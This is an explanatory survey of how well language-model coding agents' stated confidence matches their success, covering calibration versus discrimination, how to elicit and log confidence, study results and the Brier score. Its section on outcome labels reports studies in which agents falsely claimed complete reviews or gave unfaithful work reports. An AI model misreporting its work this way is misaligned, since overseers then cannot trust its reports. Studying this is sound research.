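# Calibration of stated confidence in language-model agents, and whether correction cycles improve it

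## Stated confidence, correctness and correction cycles

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model works on a task by taking actions, such as reading files or running commands, and choosing each next action based on the result of the last one. When asked, the agent can also state a probability that it has done the task correctly. Calibration is how closely these probabilities match the agent's actual success rate. A well-calibrated agent succeeds on about 70% of the tasks to which it assigns a 70% probability. Calibration matters because people use the stated probability to decide how much to rely on the work. Many agents also go through rounds of feedback and revision, which may improve the work, the stated probabilities, both or neither.

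Suppose a coding agent receives a report that customers in New Zealand see the wrong delivery date. The agent finds the function that converts times to dates, changes four lines, and reports that it is 90% sure the bug is fixed. Someone must then decide whether to merge the change into the shared code or ask a colleague to review it first.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes a bottleneck in which AI writes code faster than people can review it, and organisations have responded in opposite ways. The software company StrongDM instructs its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans", while guidelines from the security foundation OWASP and from Debian, a Linux distribution, require human review of every change. A team that wants something in between has to choose which changes to review, and the agent's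 own confidence is an obvious basis for choosing. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which changes with low confidence estimates go to human reviewers and those with high estimates are accepted without human review. It describes this as dangerous if the estimates are poorly calibrated. Cognition's *Devin 2.1* (2025) introduced a commercial version, a coding agent that marks its confidence green, yellow or red and waits for the user's approval when it is unsure of its plan.

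### What the 90% refers to

The number applies to a particular agent, not to a model alone. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model together with its harness, the surrounding software that feeds it inputs and carries out its tool calls. A track record collected with one harness may not hold for the same model in another.

A trajectory is the whole sequence of an agent's actions and observations on one task. It usually ends with a message announcing success, but that message is not evidence of success. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. The outcome label is 1 if a check independent of the agent finds that the task was done correctly, and 0 if not. For code, the check is usually a set of tests. The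 tests that failed because of the bug must now pass, along with those that passed before. A flawed check can produce a wrong label. Anthropic describes a model that "failed" a flight-booking test because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer did.

The correctness label and the stated confidence must refer to the same event. The agent's 90% could mean that the edited function runs, that it returns the right date for the reported case, or that customers everywhere now see the right date. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) separate confidence in a single step from confidence in the whole trajectory, and define the trajectory's success by the task rather than by the steps. Only confidence that the whole task succeeded is useful for deciding whether to merge the change.

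Stated confidence is the probability that the agent reports in words or numbers. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, list three other ways to get a probability from a model: the probabilities it assigns to its output tokens (the word fragments it generates), its internal representations, and the agreement among repeated answers. Stated confidence is easier to obtain, since it takes one request and no access to the model's internals. However, *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a language model has learned how people express confidence, but not how often they are right when they express it. That is a good reason to test stated confidence against many outcomes before relying on it, since it can track success quite well or not at all.

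### Calibration and discrimination

A single outcome can hardly show that a stated confidence of 90% was wrong. If an agent states 90% confidence in a delivery-date fix and the fix fails, that may be the one failure in ten expected at that confidence. Judging the agent's calibration requires a record of many tasks, each with a stated confidence and an outcome label.

The record shows the base rate, which is the share of tasks that the agent gets right. This rate depends on the tasks as much as on the agent. The same agent may fix nearly every spelling mistake in a help page but get most changes that touch a dozen files wrong, so always reporting 90% confidence could be accurate in one repository and far too high in another. Overconfidence is the mean stated confidence minus the base rate, when that difference is positive.

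Suppose an agent attempts 100 bug fixes, 50 easy and 50 hard. It gets 40 of the easy ones right and 20 of the hard ones, for a base rate of 60%. Here are three ways in which it might have stated its confidence, with the fixes themselves unchanged:

| Style of statement | On easy fixes (80% succeed) | On hard fixes (40% succeed) | Mean | Calibrated? | Discriminates? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
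| Constant | 60% | 60% | 60% | yes | no |
| Inflated | 95% | 85% | 90% | no | yes |
| Matched | 80% | 40% | 60% | yes | yes |

Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to tasks that succeed than to tasks that fail. The constant style has no discrimination because it gives every task 60%, but it is perfectly calibrated because exactly 60% of the tasks succeed. Both Wang et al. and Lin et al. use this case to show that calibration alone doesn't make confidence informative. A manager could use the constant 60% to estimate how much repair work the next hundred fixes will cause, but it wouldn't help a reviewer with time to read only thirty of them decide which ones to read.

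The inflated style has the opposite fault. It correctly gives easy fixes higher confidence than hard ones, but every number is too high. Clinical prediction models can have the same problem. *Calibration*, a paper on these models, warns that an algorithm can discriminate well while overestimating risk for all patients, whether or not they had the event. Estimates can also be too low. *A clinician's guide for developing a prediction model* gives the example of a high-risk and a low-risk patient with predicted risks of 7% and 1%, where the observed risks are 70% and 10%. The model ranks the two patients correctly, but its percentages are too inaccurate to use in planning treatment.

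Suppose the team merges without review whenever the agent reports 90% or more. Under the inflated style, all 50 easy fixes go in. Someone who takes the 95% at face value expects two or three bad merges and gets ten. Under the matched style, nothing reaches 90%. If the team lowers its threshold to 80%, the same 50 fixes go in and the same ten fail, but the team expected ten failures. Calibration therefore lets people set the threshold according to how much harm a bad merge would do, without first studying the agent's history. Without discrimination, no threshold would separate safer fixes from riskier ones.

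The inflated style is also easier to repair than the constant style. A lookup table built from past results could convert it to the matched style by replacing every 95% with 80% and every 85% with 40%. No table can do this for the constant style, because it would have to replace the same number with 80% in some cases and 40% in others.

Zero overconfidence is a weaker condition than calibration. If the agent swapped the matched numbers, reporting 40% on easy fixes and 80% on hard ones, its mean stated confidence would still equal the base rate, but a team that used those numbers to choose which changes to read would read the wrong half. Single measures such as the Brier score, which penalises each stated probability by its distance from the outcome, depend on both properties, so a poor score alone doesn't show which one is at fault.

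### One correction cycle

A correction cycle is one round of acting, receiving feedback and changing something before acting again. In the delivery-date case, the agent edits the function and states 90% confidence. Then a test with an Auckland address fails because the function uses the server's time zone instead of the customer's. Something changes in response, and the agent acts again, on this bug or the next one, and states its confidence again. The agent states its confidence before seeing each test result because a probability stated afterwards would mostly repeat the result.

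Working systems follow much the same loop. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) describes one in which each iteration starts with a choice to propose a new approach, refine the current solution, or debug it. One component picks useful entries from a library of skills, another writes the next solution using those skills and a history of earlier attempts, and an evaluator runs the solution and returns feedback. A "skill writer" may then record lessons from the round. The loop as described doesn't include a stated probability, so researchers studying calibration would have to ask for one after the solution is written and before the evaluator runs.

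Almost any part of the system can change. In *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025) list the model, its context (the prompt and any memory), its tools, and the architecture that connects these components. They also distinguish adaptation during a task, to solve the current problem, from adaptation between tasks, to prepare for future ones. They call an agent "self-evolving" only if the change persists. An agent that rewrites four lines because someone told it to may be unchanged afterwards, in which case it would not meet this definition.

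### Three things a cycle may improve

The most immediate target of a correction cycle is the current answer. For example, after a test fails, an agent switches to the customer's time zone. The test then passes, and customers in New Zealand see the right date.

A correction that fixes one answer may not improve later answers to similar tasks. If, two weeks later, the agent gets a bug in the invoicing code that involves the same confusion about time zones and uses the server's time zone again, the first correction repaired a function but had no lasting effect on the agent. Whether this counts as a repeated error depends on a matching rule, which someone has to set in advance. A correction can also make later answers worse. If the agent learns to "always use the customer's time zone", it may break the warehouse schedule, which should run on warehouse time.

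Correction can still change the stated confidence, even if the code gets no better. An agent whose time-zone fixes usually fail might start reporting 40% confidence in them. Its fixes would fail as often as before, but the reviewer would know to check them closely.

Correctness, calibration and the ability to tell good fixes from bad ones are separate, but a gain in one is easily mistaken for a gain in another. Suppose an agent reports 90% confidence on every task and succeeds on 60% of them. If better tools raise its success rate to 90%, its overconfidence disappears. An observer who looks only at calibration might conclude that the correction cycles taught the agent to judge its own work, but it still reports 90% on everything and can't tell its good fixes from its bad ones. An agent with well-matched confidence can also become underconfident if it gets better at the work but keeps reporting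 the old probabilities, so its calibration worsens as its answers improve. Instructing an overconfident agent to "be more cautious in your estimates" might lower every number by twenty points, which would reduce its overconfidence without improving the fixes or changing how it ranks them.

### Where the feedback comes from

In unaided self-correction, a model reviews its own answer without outside feedback. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, call this intrinsic self-correction and use two forms of it. In the shorter form, the model answers a question, then reconsiders the question and its answer together. In the longer form, it writes a critique before reconsidering. Outside feedback gives the model information about the error from another source, such as a test result, a tool, a person or a known answer.

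The distinction matters because, as Stav and colleagues note, a gain obtained with outside feedback doesn't show that a model can recognise its own mistakes. If the merge-queue team's agent repairs its date handling only after the Auckland test fails, the correction cycle helps only with mistakes that somebody has written a test to catch.

Outside information can enter an experiment even when the model appears to be working unaided. For example, an experimenter might ask the model to "check your work" only on the tasks it got wrong, or stop the revisions as soon as the answer is right. The model never sees the correct answer, but the experimenter uses it to decide when the model revises, and nobody would have it in real use. Tests that the agent writes for itself are harder to classify. Running them provides information from outside the model about how the code behaves. But the same model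 wrote both the code and the test's expected results, so if both wrongly assume the server's time zone, the test passes even though the code is wrong.

Confidence can itself serve as the feedback. Gao and colleagues list self-confidence among the internal signals that may drive a change, as when an agent revises the answers it rated low. If its ratings separate correct answers from wrong ones poorly, the agent will revise some correct answers and keep some wrong ones that it rated high.

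### Where the lesson goes

A correction typed into a conversation is often available only until the session ends. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent Claude Code states that each session begins with a fresh context window, which is the text the model can read while it works. Later sessions therefore start without the correction unless something saves it.

A lesson can also go into the prompt as a standing instruction that the agent reads every time. Claude Code loads such instructions from a project file, and Anthropic advises adding to the file when the agent makes the same mistake a second time. The model may not follow these instructions. Anthropic recommends keeping the file under 200 lines, because longer files reduce adherence, and warns that the model may pick arbitrarily between contradictory instructions. To guarantee that an action is blocked, the user needs a hook, which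 is configured to run regardless of what the model does.

A stored memory is kept outside the model and holds records from earlier work. Claude Code writes notes from users' corrections and loads them at the start of each conversation. Other systems keep larger collections and fetch only what seems relevant to the task. The records can take different forms. Among the systems that *ENGRAM* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews, Reflexion stores feedback in words and Voyager stores programs that the agent can run again. Stored memory is hard to separate from the prompt, since a written note has to enter the model's context before it can affect anything. A good note about time zones doesn't help with the invoicing bug if the search doesn't retrieve it. Notes can also be about confidence rather than code, for instance "most of the last ten time-zone fixes failed".

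Finally, training can put the lesson into the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its output. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a coding model whose developers used users' responses as a training signal and could release an updated version as often as every five hours. A lesson in the weights takes up no room in the prompt and needs no retrieval, but a person cannot read, correct or delete it as text. Changes to the weights can also be temporary. Gao and colleagues describe a method that updates the model for one difficult input and then resets it.

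Some systems store lessons both as written records and in the model's weights, and must decide when a record is no longer needed. Yang and colleagues argue that training on a lesson isn't enough to justify withdrawing its record, because the trained model may still depend on it. They compare the trained model without the records to the original model with them, using held-out examples. The system withdraws the records for a skill only if the trained model performs well enough without them.

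## Asking an agent how confident it is, and recording what happened

How a team asks an agent for its confidence affects the numbers the agent gives, so the team should decide how to ask before the first task runs and keep the method fixed.

### What to ask about, and when

The question has to define success. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) includes a definition for each kind of task in its prompts, because a model may otherwise assume the wrong one. For example, only some users count clean, well-documented code as part of success. The definition should match the check that will decide whether the agent succeeded. Otherwise, some of the apparent miscalibration will come from the agent misunderstanding what counts as success.

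A team can ask an agent partway through a task how likely the whole task is to succeed. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) collects this probability at every step, instead of confidence in the step itself, because long tasks have many valid routes and it is often unclear whether a single step was correct.

The team can ask before the work, to help decide whether to assign the task, during it, to help decide whether to stop, or afterwards, to help decide whether to accept the result. The event being predicted changes slightly between these points. If an agent fixes a bug in six attempts out of ten, the right answer beforehand is 60%. Afterwards there is one patch, which either works or doesn't, so a perfect reviewer would say 0% or 100%. Later estimates should therefore separate successes from failures better than earlier ones, if the model can use information from the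 attempt.

### Who answers

The acting agent can see its whole trajectory, but asking it a question may change what it does next. To avoid this, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), who studied agents' forecasts of their own running time in *AgentTime*, collected the forecasts in a separate session. For questions about finished work, they copied the agent's session and questioned the copy. Copying the session also works for confidence, since the copy contains everything the agent saw and the original run continues undisturbed.

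The team can also ask a fresh agent built on the same model, which sees only what the team shows it. Its confidence may depend on who appears to have done the work. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) tests this by presenting the same answer once as the model's own and once as the user's. In a small comparison on 25 coding tasks, Kaddour and colleagues found that GPT-5.2-Codex gave a mean confidence of 74% for its own patches and 51% for Gemini 3 Pro's. Gemini gave 72% for its own and 91% for GPT's. GPT's patches succeeded more often in the full study, so both models' ratings may partly reflect quality.

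### Wording and number format

Small changes in wording can change an agent's answer. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) tried seven versions of the confidence request, varying the scale, the key word ("probability", "certainty" or "confidence") and whether the answer was a number or a phrase. Stated confidence was less stable across these versions than when the request stayed fixed. In the running-time study, replacing "complete" with "finish" shifted the forecasts by about 11% for Claude Fable 5 and 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A team that rewrites its prompt between correction cycles can easily mistake the effect of the new prompt for learning.

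Most studies ask for a whole number from 0 to 100. The prompt in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) tells the model that 0 means almost no chance of being correct, 70 means "moderately confident", and 100 means total certainty. For calibration, a more precise explanation of 70 would be "about seven in ten tasks like this would succeed", since that is how the team will score it.

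Verbal labels such as "fairly confident" have to be converted into probabilities, which makes them harder to use than they look. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) first assigned each label the accuracy that the model had achieved when using it, which would make any set of labels look calibrated. The study then switched to a fixed conversion, and the labels correlated only weakly with the numbers the model gave for the same questions.

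### Missing answers

Sometimes the agent gives no number, or writes one that the software can't read. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* replaces such answers with 0.5, which affects the results. Suppose an agent states 90% on 80 tasks and gives no usable number on 20. Counting the missing answers as 50% lowers its mean confidence to 82%, so it looks eight points less overconfident even though it expressed no doubt. If the missing answers are mostly on failed tasks, the default also makes the agent appear less confident when it fails than when it succeeds.

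Leaving out answers with no stated confidence can also mislead. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave agents 41 questions about a folder of financial documents, three times each. When the folder also contained irrelevant files, Fable 5 produced 122 scored answers. Four had no confidence number, and all four were wrong. Its accuracy was 78% with those answers and about 81% without them. Kaddour and colleagues' chart of Gemini's estimates after the work shows 95 tasks instead of 100, and they don't explain the other five. It is safest to record a missing estimate as a blank, report how many blanks there were among successes and failures, and check whether the conclusions change when the blanks are treated differently.

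### One hundred coding tasks, four ways of asking

Kaddour and colleagues compared several of these choices on the same 100 tasks, drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro. The software changes in this benchmark average 107 lines across about four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the tasks, and separate agents built on the same models estimated the chances of success.

The agent asked for an estimate before the work began could read the code and its history but couldn't run or change anything. A second agent judged the unfinished trajectory after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. A third reviewed the finished patch. The fourth method also asked an agent after the work was done, but told it to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

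The table gives the mean stated confidence and AUROC for three of these. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure (0.5 is chance). The ranges are 95% intervals, included where Kaddour and colleagues report them.

| Model and share of tasks solved | Before the work | After the work | After, looking for bugs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
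| GPT-5.2-Codex, 35% | 70%; 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 73%; 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 61%; 0.55 (0.42–0.68) |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 22% | 99%; 0.53 | 77%; 0.51 | 62%; 0.57 (0.43–0.70) |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 27% | 64%; 0.64 (0.49–0.78) | 61%; 0.55 (0.42–0.67) | 47%; 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

The overconfidence is far too large to be explained by sampling error. The evidence on ranking is much weaker. Only one of the published intervals, for Claude looking for bugs, lies entirely above chance. All three models ranked tasks slightly better before the work than after it, but none of the differences is statistically significant, and the models' results are not independent because they shared the same 100 tasks. Still, there is no sign of the improvement we would expect from seeing the actual patch.

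Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible patch reassures the reviewer. In one task involving a dark-mode setting in the web browser qutebrowser, the agent that was asked beforehand put the chance of success at 45%, warning that it might not find the exact setting name without outside documentation. The agent that saw the patch thought the logic seemed sound and gave 82%, but the patch failed.

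Combining the before and after estimates can improve ranking while worsening calibration. For GPT, taking the higher of the two gave its best AUROC, 0.68, but also its worst overconfidence, 44 points. Taking the lower reduced GPT's calibration error compared with the after estimate alone.

#### Doubt during the work

Confidence fell as the trajectories went on. Claude's mean estimate went from 58% to 37% to 17%, ending below its true success rate of 27%. GPT's went from 67% to 63% to 47%, and Gemini's from 87% to 80% to 67%. Confidence fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed, so the falling averages don't show that the agents were recognising their failures. The average estimates for successes and failures stayed within five points of each other, and Claude's dropped slightly more on successes (46 points) than on failures (38).

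Gemini is a partial exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64, though it had only 22 successes to rank. A live system could not copy this design exactly, because nobody knows when a run is 75% complete until it has ended. It would have to prompt the agent for its confidence after a fixed number of steps or a fixed time.

#### Looking for bugs

The bug-finding prompt produced the lowest calibration error for every model, but it cost $0.52 per task instead of $0.23. A prompt can reduce calibration error by helping the agent notice real faults or by making it lower all its estimates. Kaddour and colleagues distinguished these effects by comparing how far estimates fell on successes and failures.

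For GPT, the prompt lowered confidence by 11 points on successes and 12 on failures, and ranking didn't improve. For Claude the drops were 8 and 16 points, and for Gemini 5 and 18, which suggests that these models did find real bugs, although neither difference is statistically significant. In one such case, a reviewer gave a one-line fix for OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue, an 85% chance of working. The bug-finding reviewer noticed that a later function would still leave out the new field, and gave 25% to the fix, which failed.

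Kaddour and colleagues add that a simple rescaling of GPT's ordinary estimates has a calibration error of 0.01, against 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt. They used Platt scaling, which fits a curve from stated confidence to observed success, but they don't mention testing the curve on tasks that weren't used to fit it. If they used the same 100 tasks for both, the 0.01 is weak evidence about new tasks. When estimates barely separate successes from failures, the curve can get a low error by mapping nearly all of them to about 35%, the success rate on the tasks it was fitted to. The conclusion that the prompt added no information for GPT doesn't depend on this figure, because it also follows from the equal drops.

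### Before one-step tasks, and after every tool call

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, used larger sets of tasks and asked the acting model itself how confident it was. Their first experiment used 1,140 short Python problems from the benchmark BigCodeBench. For each problem, the model gave the probability that it would solve it in one attempt, and separately tried to solve it. They warned the model in the prompt that a failure after a confident prediction would be "a very costly mistake".

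A reasoning model can work out the whole solution privately before giving its "advance" estimate, so Barkan and colleagues turned reasoning off. These results therefore describe models in a mode that people may not use for real work. All of the Llama, GPT and Claude models were overconfident despite the warning, but most ranked problems better than chance. Newer Claude models, up to Sonnet 4.5, were less overconfident and tended to rank better. The Llama and GPT families showed no such trend.

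Barkan and colleagues' third experiment used longer tasks, 499 of them from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent repairs a reported software issue. Ten OpenAI and Claude models had up to 70 tool calls per task. After each call, the agent estimated its chance of resolving the issue with the calls it had left, and after submitting, it estimated whether its edits had worked. The estimates mostly did not improve as the agents learned about the tasks, although the researchers had expected them to. Every Claude Sonnet model grew more overconfident on average, and only GPT-4o became much less so. Four of the ten models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 with reasoning off, ranked tasks by chance of success significantly better after submission than after the first call.

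The Sonnet models' ranking of tasks by confidence improved at first, then became worse than when they started. They quickly became confident on the tasks they went on to solve, but their confidence then slowly rose on the tasks they would fail, which removed the difference. The reasoning models did no better than the others.

This looks like the opposite of Kaddour and colleagues' result, where confidence fell during the work. The two studies are hard to compare because they used different models and tasks. They also differed in who gave the estimates. In one it was the acting agent, and in the other it was a separate agent looking for signs of confusion in another agent's unfinished work. That difference alone might explain why confidence rose in one study and fell in the other. Nobody has tested this on the same trajectories, though doing so would take little effort.

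Two details of the third experiment matter to anyone repeating it. The instructions said that the quality of the agents' estimates mattered, not whether the agents succeeded, which might affect how hard they tried. When an agent finished early, its last estimate was used for all the remaining steps, so the averages for late steps mix current estimates with old ones from finished runs.

### More recent models

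Stronger models are not reliably better calibrated. In Sánchez's document tasks, with only the relevant files in the folder, GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 of its answers a confidence of 90% or more. Its mean confidence was 98.5%, but only 83% of its answers were right. Fable 5 gave 97 answers a confidence of 90% or more, with a mean of 94.5%, and 95% of them were right. But only 65% of the 20 answers it rated between 80% and 89% were right. These are all question-answering tasks from a single author at a start-up. Each question appears three times, so the results are weaker evidence than 123 separate tasks would provide.

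*Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to estimate their chance of success on computer terminal tasks after reading only the task description. On the easier of two benchmarks, mean confidence exceeded the success rate by 13 points for GLM-5.2, 22 for Tmax-9B and 38 for Qwen3.5-9B. On the harder one, the gaps were 15, 24 and 41 points. The models lowered their estimates for the harder tasks, but by less than their success rates fell. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested newer agents, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, but their main experiments concern running time, and an agent that predicts its running time well may still predict its success poorly.

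### Does the agent act on the number?

If a team applies its own threshold to the agent's stated confidence, it only needs to know whether that confidence tracks success. If the agent itself decides when to ask for help, the team also needs to know whether the agent's decisions follow its stated confidence.

*Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) found that language models often don't act on the confidence they state. The study tested seven older models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small. The models gave probabilities for real forecasting questions and then placed bets at market odds, with instructions to bet according to their beliefs. Each model bet on the side implied by its own probability at most 79% of the time. Most had correctly placed a similar bet on a coin toss, so a failure to understand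 betting doesn't explain the mismatch.

In another test, the models answered trivia questions and could call a search tool when unsure. They tended to search more when their confidence was low, but the relationship was only moderate, and Mistral Small's searches had almost no relationship to its stated confidence. Better calibration only weakly predicted more consistent behaviour, though seven models are too few to settle that.

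*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* contains a similar mismatch. A correct answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two, and passing scored zero, so answering was worthwhile whenever the chance of being right exceeded two thirds. Yet the model often passed on questions where it had put its confidence at 90 or higher.

Barkan and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion. When their models chose whether to accept paid coding contracts, nearly all the choices fitted a consistent threshold on stated confidence. The design may explain part of the disagreement. Their models wrote the probability and then the decision in one reply, so the decision could simply follow from the number. Pal and colleagues collected bets and search decisions separately from the confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to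 Drive Behavior* (2026) also measures confidence separately, on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, and uses it to predict when four models, including GPT-4o, later declined to answer. It finds that confidence affects whether the models answer, but its main measure of confidence comes from token probabilities, not from what the models say.

Asking a model to state its confidence can change how it behaves. When Pal and colleagues told the three open models, Llama, Gemma and Mistral, to end their first answer with a percentage, the models more consistently defended confident answers and gave up doubtful ones. If a team asks for confidence in testing but not in deployment, the deployed agent may behave slightly differently from the one it tested.

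### Why the label must come from somewhere else

Taking the outcome label from the agent's own report defeats the purpose of measuring calibration. An agent that wrongly believes it has fixed a bug will probably state high confidence and also report success, so the record would show excellent calibration even though the bug remains.

Agents' reports of their own work are often wrong. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) introduced OverclaimBench, five tasks in which an agent must review a collection of files. The files fit within every model's context window, so each agent could have read them all. Software checked the agent's tool calls to see which files it had opened, and counted a file as opened if the agent saw even one line unique to it. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared the agent's report with that record.

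Over 1,140 runs by twelve models, 67.9% of the reviews were incomplete. Of the incomplete reviews, 80.4% were misleading. The model claimed the review was complete in 52.8% of them and didn't mention the gap in another 27.5%. The misleading share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Recording the models' claims as fact would have marked 409 incomplete reviews as complete. The models were Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra and Sol, Grok-4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5.3 and its Flash version, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B.

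Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents that wrongly claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. These rates shouldn't be applied to agents' work in general, because the tasks were designed to demand thorough reading after simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce false claims. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may put that model at a disadvantage in the results.

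*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found similar evidence in ordinary work. Of 435 reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents, 37% contained at least one false or unsupported claim. That figure counts errors about details as well as false claims of success, so it doesn't measure what share of labels would be wrong if a team trusted the reports.

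An independent check can be wrong too. Sánchez's grading software rejected some correct answers because of their format, such as "$8.4M" where it expected "$8.4 million". Across the six models tested, 72% of the answers marked wrong had a stated confidence of at least 80. That share fell to about 50% after a provisional correction of the grading, so some of the apparent overconfidence came from grading errors. A team should therefore have people inspect a sample of labels, including both 1s and 0s, without seeing the agent's confidence.

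### What to log

The record should contain enough detail for someone to recalculate every score and reconsider every exclusion. The team should save the stated confidence before it runs the check, with a timestamp. One row for the delivery-date bug might look like this:

| Field | Example | What it guards against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task and version | Delivery-date bug, code as of 3 March | Comparing different tasks |
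| Agent | Model version, harness version, reasoning setting | Crediting correction with the effect of an upgrade |
| Attempt and cycle | Second attempt, after the Auckland test failed | Mixing first tries with corrected ones |
| Event | "All tests for this issue pass, and no earlier test breaks" | Confidence and label that refer to different things |
| Moment | After the patch, before the tests, at tool call 31 | Mixing forecasts with reviews |
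| Who answered | Copy of the finished session, with the full trajectory | Confusing a change of reviewer with a change in the agent |
| Prompt | Exact text | Wording effects that look like learning |
| Raw reply and number | "About 90%", stored as 0.90; blank if unreadable, with the reason | Hidden defaults |
| Agent's action | Requested a merge without asking for help | Assuming that behaviour follows confidence |
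| Agent's report | "Fixed and tested" | Using a claim as the label |
| Outcome label | 0 | |
| Source of the label | Test suite version 12, run by the build server | Grading changes and grader errors |

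## Scoring confidence with the Brier score, calibration error and correlation

A log of stated confidences and outcome labels can be scored in several ways, and different scores often rank two agents differently. To see how the scores differ, suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks. It states 90% confidence on 60 of them and succeeds on 36, then states 60% confidence on the other 40 and succeeds on 12.

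The agent succeeded on 48% of tasks, but its mean stated confidence was 78%, so it was overconfident by 30 points. Its confidence was still somewhat informative, because the tasks it rated higher succeeded 60% of the time and the others only 30%.

### The Brier score

The Brier score is the average of (x − y)² over all tasks, where x is the stated confidence as a number between 0 and 1 and y is the outcome label. In the log, each success at 90% adds 0.01 to the total and each failure adds 0.81. At 60%, each success adds 0.16 and each failure adds 0.36. The total over the 100 tasks is 31.8, so the Brier score is 0.318. About 60% of the total comes from the 24 tasks that failed after the agent stated 90%.

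A lower Brier score is better. An agent scores 0 only if it states 100% on every success and 0% on every failure, and the worst possible score is 1. Always stating 50% gives 0.25 regardless of the outcomes. Some older scores are twice as large and range from 0 to 2, because Brier's *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain".

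Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau, and he wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system". The squared error achieves this, and the proof is short. Suppose the true chance of success on a task is p and the agent states x. With probability p the task succeeds and the score is (1 − x)². Otherwise it fails and the score is x². The expected score is therefore

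p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = x² − 2px + p = (x − p)² + p(1 − p).

The agent's statement affects only the first term, which is zero when x = p and positive everywhere else, so stating the true chance is the only way to get the lowest expected score. A rule with this property is called strictly proper.

Under this formula, an error of 0.1 in the forecast raises the expected score by only 0.01, whatever the true chance is, as Hoessly (2025) points out in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*. The term p(1 − p) is usually much larger, and it does not depend on the stated confidence. If a task's true chance rises from 10% to 20%, the expected score rises by 0.07 even if the forecast matches the true chance exactly.

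Agents usually state whole percentages, so they can't always state p exactly. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adapts the definition to language models by requiring that the best response be the available number closest to the true chance, and proves that a version of the Brier score meets this requirement. Rounding to whole percentages adds at most 0.000025 to the expected score. Rounding to ten evenly spaced levels from 0 to 1 can add about 0.003, which is still small.

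The incentives a scoring rule creates matter even when the agent never sees its score, because the people running the agent respond to the score. If they try five confidence prompts and keep the one with the best score, an improper rule will lead them to keep a prompt that makes the agent misreport its confidence. The same thing happens faster when developers use the score as a training reward.

### A points rule that rewards exaggeration

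Here is a rule that looks fair but isn't. If the answer is right, the agent gains its stated percentage in points. If the answer is wrong, it loses that many. Its expected gain on a task is

px − (1 − p)x = x(2p − 1).

When p is above one half, the bracket is positive and every extra point of stated confidence raises the expected total. The agent therefore maximizes its expected total by saying 100%, whether it is 51% or 99% sure. When p is below one half, it does so by saying 0%. Averaging the absolute difference between x and y, rather than the squared difference, creates the same incentive.

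In the log, the agent's actual statements earn 120 points. Statements of 60% and 30%, which match the success rates of the two groups, would earn 240, and statements of 100% and 0% would earn 1,200. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, the matched statements come first at 0.228, followed by the actual statements at 0.318 and the extreme ones at 0.36.

Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, used this points rule as a calibration score for four models on 200 reasoning and mathematics questions. They read a positive total as a sign that a model is generally more confident when it is right. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest total, 13,795, and got 169 questions right. A model that gave the same answers but stated a confidence of 100 for every one would have scored 13,800.

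The lowest total was −1,785, for Llama-4-Scout, which got 73 right. Saadat and Nemzer call this systematic overconfidence on wrong answers, but a perfectly calibrated model with the same answers would have scored even lower, −1,971, if it had always stated its exact success rate of 36.5%. A model that always states the same confidence gets a negative total whenever more than half its answers are wrong. The four models' totals fall in the same order as their accuracy, and this scoring rule would tend to produce that order even if none of the models could tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

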